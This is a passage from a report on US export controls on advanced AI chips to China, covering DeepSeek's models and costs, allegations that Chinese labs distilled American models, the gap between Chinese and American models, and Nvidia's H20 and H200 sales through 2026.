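A fourth set of controls covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An exporter who knew that a chip or part was going into such a machine in China needed a licence. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, SenseTime and iFlytek.

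Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* describes the package as unprecedented. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it over two weeks, without the usual comment period, and expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. Companies complained afterwards that only a few specialists could understand the rules and that smaller firms would give up legal sales to be safe. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts.

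### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). The current formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so in practice TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip can usually process about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so TPP is much the same at either length. Where it differs, BIS uses the highest value.

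Data sheets often list a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS counts only the ordinary, "dense" speed.

- **A100:** Nvidia gives a dense speed of 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so the TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.
- **H100:** Nvidia gives 3,958 trillion at 8 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
- **H20:** Nvidia designed this chip for China after the 2023 revision. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives 296 trillion at 8 bits, and 296 × 8 = 2,368.

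In 2022 BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the A100, using an earlier version of TPP. It hasn't raised the limit since, although Nvidia's B200 of 2024 has a TPP of about 36,000. A fixed limit suits Sullivan's aim, because the gap between what China may buy and what Americans can buy grows with each new generation of chips. It also covers more ordinary products over time. By 2023 it covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

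Under the 2022 test's second condition, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results, so slow links leave processors idle. The A100's links run at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400, a figure reported in Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The H800 was an H100 with the same reduction. Both kept their full speed for AI arithmetic, and engineers could partly make up for the slower links by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia processors, including 100,000 A800s. DeepSeek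 later trained models on H800s.

BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted. On 17 October 2023 it announced a new test, to take effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). Within a week it told Nvidia to apply the main limit immediately. Under the new test, links no longer matter, and a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres.

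| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The A800 and H800 fail the new test on TPP alone. The density limit is meant to prevent the next workaround, selling many small chips in place of one large one. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,979 but would be as dense as the original, so it would still need a licence. Cutting it into ten would bring each piece down to 1,583, below the lower TPP limit, but wiring so many together wastes time and electricity.

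For a middle band of chips, sellers can notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. This band starts at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, or 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 falls just short of it as well. Nvidia kept the large silicon die of the H100 but disabled much of its computing circuitry, which reduced both TPP and density.

TPP does not account for memory, however, and the H20 reads from memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35. A chip running a language model must read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so a chip with fast memory can run a finished model well even if it is slow at training one. The H20 was therefore more useful than one would expect from its TPP, and the US government began requiring export licences for it in 2025.

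The 2023 revision also covered more countries. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It therefore required licences for exports to dozens of other countries, and for sales almost anywhere to companies headquartered in China.

### Memory and machines in December 2024

By 2024 BIS was paying more attention to the chips China might make for itself. Huawei could design an AI processor and SMIC could manufacture it, but the processor still needed foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS required a licence for memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. All HBM in production was above that limit. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square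 millimetres, which works out to more than 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

The control applies only to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. HBM already packaged with a processor is covered by the rules for that processor, so Nvidia could still export the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM, to China.

The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS had found that Chinese factories were buying foreign machines instead of American ones. It now claimed control over many of these foreign machines if they contained even one chip made with American tools, and told exporters to presume that any chip in them had been made with such tools. Machines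 from the Netherlands and Japan were mostly exempt because both governments had introduced their own controls in 2023.

Some of the changes show that Chinese manufacturers had read the earlier rules closely. BIS had defined advanced working memory by the width of its smallest features, so companies could stack or rearrange the cells to fit in more memory without crossing the threshold. BIS switched to measuring cell size and how much data fits into a given area. It also warned suppliers about factories that make ordinary chips in one building and advanced chips in another that is physically connected to it. BIS treats the two buildings as one unless the supplier can show otherwise.

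China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). BIS published the memory control on 2 December but did not require compliance until the 31st, which gave Samsung time to ship an estimated 7 million memory stacks to China that month. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so these would have been enough for about 875,000 processors. In 2022, BIS had defended its haste by warning about this kind of stockpiling.

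### How many AI chips China can make

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The phone proved that SMIC could make such chips in quantity without EUV machines, though it did not show how many SMIC could make or at what cost.

Yield, the share of finished chips that work, is one clue. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed people, that Huawei's yield on AI processors had reached almost 40%, up from about 20% a year before. Yields are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, yield is

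$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ the number of defects per unit of area. If 40% of processors measuring 6 square centimetres work, the same production line should get about 86% of phone chips measuring 1 square centimetre right. A good phone chip is therefore weak evidence about AI processors. Nor does yield alone give total output, which also depends on how many wafers SMIC sets aside for Huawei, a number neither company publishes.

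Estimates of total output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later put the number at about 800,000. Output is hard to estimate partly because Huawei had a hidden supply from Taiwan. In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which had unknowingly produced it for a company ordering on Huawei's behalf. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, reported that Huawei obtained more than 2 million pieces of silicon this way. Each 910C processor combines two pieces, so this was enough for about a million processors. Counting every Ascend chip as SMIC's work therefore overstates SMIC's output.

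BIS responded in January 2025 with the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out checks for chip factories and packaging companies. A factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packager attests that it is not.

The comparison with Nvidia is more reliable than the count of chips, because the gap is so large that even big errors in the estimates would not erase it. Huawei advertises its Ascend 950 at about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 8,000, half the H100's and less than a quarter of the B200's. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure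 for 2026, less than 4%, fits that decline. Both forecasts would be too low if Chinese companies learned to make good HBM sooner than expected.

Huawei makes up for some of the difference by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs. According to SemiAnalysis, it does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system and uses about four times as much electricity. China has the electricity, but it is short of chips, so a design that needs five times as many suits it poorly.

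### China's share of compute, and smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to China. Measuring the controls' effect would also require knowing how much China would have bought without them. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough comparison. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, China, including Hong Kong, provided 26% of the company's revenue. Three years later it provided 13%. Sales there had grown from $7.1 billion to a record $17.1 billion, but sales elsewhere had grown faster. These figures include graphics cards for games and are based on where Nvidia sends the bill, which isn't always where the chips end up.

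Smuggled chips make all such estimates less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers know only about the cases that came to light and must guess at the rest. If the middle figure is right, smugglers brought in nearly as many chips in 2024 as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were probably better.

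Court cases are firmer evidence but cover only people who were caught. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Its members allegedly gave false destinations and relabelled the chips with the name of an invented company, Sandkyan. In July 2025 the Financial Times had reported, based on sales contracts and company filings, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months. Even that is small compared with the $17.1 billion that Nvidia sold there legally in a year. Smuggling weakens the controls, but a company that needs hundreds of thousands of matching chips, with repairs and software support, cannot easily rely on it.

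### What happened to the companies

Chinese toolmakers have done very well. Naura, the largest, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. SMIC's revenue reached a record $8 billion in 2024, but its profit had fallen by almost three quarters in two years, from $1.8 billion to $0.5 billion. The company was building expensive factories and competing on price in older chips. Those chips bring in most of its income and the controls barely affect them, so its accounts offer little evidence about AI chips.

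China spent heavily to get ahead of the rules. According to the industry association SEMI, purchases of chipmaking equipment in China rose from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, about two fifths of the world total. Much of this went to foreign suppliers. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, earned 42% of its revenue in China in the year to June 2024. In May 2024 the Chinese government also set up a third state investment fund for chips, worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

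Patent counts seem to point the same way, but they are weak evidence. The law firm Mathys & Squire counted about 47,000 Chinese semiconductor patent applications in 2023–24, up 42% in a year. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and Chinese local governments long paid companies to file them. The rise could reflect more research, more subsidies or simply a greater readiness to file. It also doesn't show whether SMIC can use the inventions in a factory.

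In the most careful research on American companies, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar suppliers whose customers did not. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected around the announcements, a total loss of $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment later declined. These suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new ones in America or allied countries. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the controls from general trends better than a before-and-after comparison would. The study is less informative about the October 2022 controls because it mostly covers controls on named customers, many from before 2022, when no AI boom was creating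 other buyers.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that the controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have. China has capable engineers and plenty of money and electricity, so if its companies still have a small share of the world's compute, they must lack chips. Chinese executives have agreed, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Even a company that manages to train one excellent model can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers when it has fewer chips.

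Critics answer that China's shortage is temporary and that the controls are helping to end it. A member of Congress warned BIS after the first rules that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap American companies left. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but Naura's growth fits his argument. Chinese factories had little reason before 2022 to risk production on untested local machines, but they might now have no other choice.

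Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Made in China 2025 already had that aim, and the first state chip fund dates from 2014. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created the policy, but a less convincing one to the claim that they made it work. Before 2022 the government had money but could not persuade many companies to buy Chinese equipment.

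The two sides also disagree about revenue. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue, and with it much of the money they spend on research. No such loss has occurred so far. Nvidia's total revenue grew from $27 billion to $130 billion in the three years after January 2022, and for most of that time other customers wanted every AI chip it could supply. Critics reply that the real loss will come later. Chinese programmers who once wrote for Nvidia's software are learning to use Huawei's, and they may not return to Nvidia's, or may take Huawei's system to other countries.

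The evidence so far favors the supporters. No estimate puts Chinese production anywhere near Nvidia's, and the controls on machines and memory explain much of the difference. The critics' case depends mainly on whether China will be able to make its own EUV machines and HBM. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls will have given the United States most of a decade. How much that matters depends on how far AI advances in the meantime.

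## DeepSeek's reasoning model and the American reaction in 2025

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a language model called V3 on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had built on V3 and trained to work through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models for free, and the company reported that training V3 had cost less than $6 million.

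A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Many people read more into DeepSeek's cost figure than the company had claimed, but its engineering advances were real. The argument over how much Chinese companies learn from American models has since become a dispute between the two governments.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a traditional model, every token passes through all the parameters. V3 has a "mixture of experts" design instead. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, the experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. For a token with input $u$, the layer's output is

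$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i=1}^{256} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight, which is zero for all but the eight chosen ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. That is about an eighteenth of the model, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) points out.

The router must spread work evenly across the experts, because otherwise the chips that hold the most used experts fall behind and the other chips have to wait. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the training software lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

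DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while most developers used 16-bit numbers. The shorter numbers are faster to process and take half the memory, but they cause rounding errors that can build up over a long training run. DeepSeek limited these errors by scaling numbers in small groups and keeping the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It also scheduled the work to make up for the slow links between its Nvidia H800 chips.

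### Learning from checkable answers

V3 provided the general knowledge, and reinforcement learning turned it into a reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental version called R1-Zero, which learned without any worked examples from people, much as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Software then compared the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran a program to see whether it passed a set of tests. Each answer received a score relative to the other 15:

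$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the right answers score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. An older method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is. DeepSeek avoided the second network by comparing the answers with one another.

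R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model began to write longer solutions and to go back and check its work, although nobody had shown it how. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3, the model R1-Zero started from, had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical reasoning from the web.

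R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct solutions from an intermediate version, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
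| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 did best on tasks whose answers software can check, but it answered many fewer factual questions correctly than o1.

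### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek based it on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek estimated the extra cost of R1 at $294,000, using the same hourly price.

The number of hours is believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

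$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

To train V3 in the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the main run, each H800 would have had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a sixth of the chip's rated 8-bit speed, so DeepSeek did not need a secret stock of better chips to train the model in that time.

But the $5.6 million covers only the final training. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also omits salaries and the cost of serving users, and it is based on the price of renting chips, which is very different from the price of building a data centre. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China, and that their servers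 cost about $1.6 billion in total. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. By that comparison, V3 was several times cheaper than an earlier American model of similar ability. Amodei argued that this was roughly what to expect, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling several-fold every year. He was defending his own company's position, but the comparison is fairer than setting V3's $5.6 million against the billions that American firms were spending on data centres.

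### The "Sputnik moment" of January 2025

DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month before the sell-off, but attention grew only after R1 appeared. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, erasing about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little compute. Others expected cheaper AI to attract more users and increase demand for chips. The second view had done better by June, when Nvidia's share price had reached a new record.

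The investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries" the next day, but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and had got round the export controls to buy Nvidia's chips.

R1 only partly set off the national effort that the name "Sputnik moment" suggests. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, on 21 January, before the alarm began. DeepSeek's influence is clearer in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and ordered tests of Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. The US Navy and several states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices,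 mainly because it sends users' data to China.

Chinese leaders publicly welcomed DeepSeek. On the day R1 was released, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on his annual report. On 17 February Liang and other entrepreneurs, including the founders of Huawei and Alibaba, met Xi Jinping. Local governments and state companies then hurried to install DeepSeek's models. As far as anyone knows, the government had not planned or paid for R1, but it quickly treated the model as a national success. The attention also brought restrictions for staff. In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that some employees had been told not to travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports.

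### Two readings of the export controls

Critics of the chip controls saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed. A Chinese company had nearly caught up with OpenAI using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the rules, and the shortage had apparently pushed its engineers to find efficiencies that richer American laboratories had neglected. V3's design fits this argument fairly well, since DeepSeek worked hard to get around the H800's slow links.

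Supporters of the controls answered that V3 reflected the 2022 rules, which BIS had already replaced. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and keep using them for years, so a model released in late 2024 was weak evidence of how well the stricter rules worked. Amodei added that efficient methods make chips more valuable, because a company with the same methods and ten times the chips can train a better model.

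DeepSeek's later difficulties support the second reading. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried and failed to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The controls probably slowed the development of R1's successor, though they did not stop DeepSeek from producing one excellent model.

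### The distillation dispute

Lutnick's charge of theft referred partly to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The technique is common, and American companies use it on their own large models. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, which it published. Two of them were based on models from the American company Meta. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid.

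OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither published it. In the later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek wrote that V3's initial training used only ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such answers on purpose. The journal *Nature* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had also told reviewers that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, although it could still have used finished answers.

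The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. In a letter to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of still trying to distil American models through "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, a model Anthropic does not sell in China.

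| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

Anthropic said the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a model like R1. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, but said it traced the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns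 and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

This evidence mostly shows who used the accounts, and less about how much the companies gained. Even if DeepSeek's exchanges had averaged about 5,400 tokens, like the examples in R1's later training, they would total 0.8 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion in V3's initial training. They could matter more in later training, where R1 needed only 800,000 examples. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions against the Chinese laboratories but accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them.

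Anthropic also used its findings to defend the chip controls. It argued that people wrongly credit Chinese progress to innovation when much of it comes from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because companies that train on Claude's answers still need chips but use less compute than they would to develop the same abilities alone.

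The accusation became official policy on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memo names no company and contains no penalties. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would require a public list of offenders and allow sanctions. On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the charge could complicate Trump's coming visit to Beijing. An analyst whom O'Brien interviewed for the Associated Press thought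 that Trump might hold back because of the visit.

The list of accused companies kept growing. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored close to the best American models on popular tests. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable 5's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time between the two releases for distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether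 Moonshot had distilled his company's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind the best American models in mathematics and in a British test of hacking skills, and suggested that distillation could explain its uneven results. A distilled model learns best what its makers asked the original model about. But a company that trained its model with popular tests in mind would get similar results without copying another model.

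The Chinese government has mostly defended distillation as normal instead of discussing the accounts. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms for it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

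The charge of a double standard has some merit, since American companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The claim about fraudulent accounts is a separate question that could be resolved only with the companies' own records.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies run only on their own servers. The comparison gives a fair estimate of the gap between the countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it can overstate the gap when a Chinese company keeps its strongest model closed.

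The usual method is to find the first closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model and count the months between their releases. The results depend on the test. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the overall scores of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI reports an average for 2026 on its own general index, and it measured cyber skills separately for a report listed in its *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested cyber skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have secret questions.

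| Source | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven can both be right. An overall score averages many skills, so a model can make up for weak hacking with strong programming. Developers also know the popular tests and can prepare their models for them, which probably explains much of the difference between public and private tests. Raschka's estimate is also more recent, since it is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a week after Epoch AI published its cyber result.

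The studies even disagree about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months with V3 and then shrank to two to three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1 and is larger today. V3 and R1 appeared less than four weeks apart, so both studies could be right about that winter if V3 was well behind and R1 suddenly caught up. But they conflict about what has happened since, partly because a small change in a model's score can match it with a different rival and shift the estimated gap by several months.

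### The proofs of autumn 2026

These comparisons exclude unreleased models. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by such a model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month it published a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and five outside experts accepted the proof in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). In November OpenAI answered a decades-old question by proving exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size.

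An American company produced these proofs, which are a greater scientific achievement than winning at Go. It is unclear whether either government has made them part of its national story. That may still happen, since the best-known accounts of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" date from 2017, more than a year after the match in Seoul.

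## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's main AI chip for China, but it let them resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December it also allowed sales of the H200, which does almost seven times as much arithmetic. Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres, because by then the Chinese government was restricting them too. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

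### The H20 loses its market twice

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the US export limits of 2023, and it sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025. On 9 April the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to export the chips to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and parts it had already ordered.

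In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences for H20 sales to China, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to talks about Chinese rare earths. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the American government 15% of their revenue from such sales. According to Fortune (2025), the government had not published a regulation for the payment when Nvidia reported its results later that month. Nvidia thought it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

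US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden functions that would let outsiders track or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but the suspicion had some basis because members of Congress had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

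Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. That was almost 99% less than in the spring, and less than a thousandth of the $57 billion in revenue announced on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The April licence requirement had closed the market for three months, and Beijing's discouragement reduced sales by nearly as much without a formal ban.

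### A better chip

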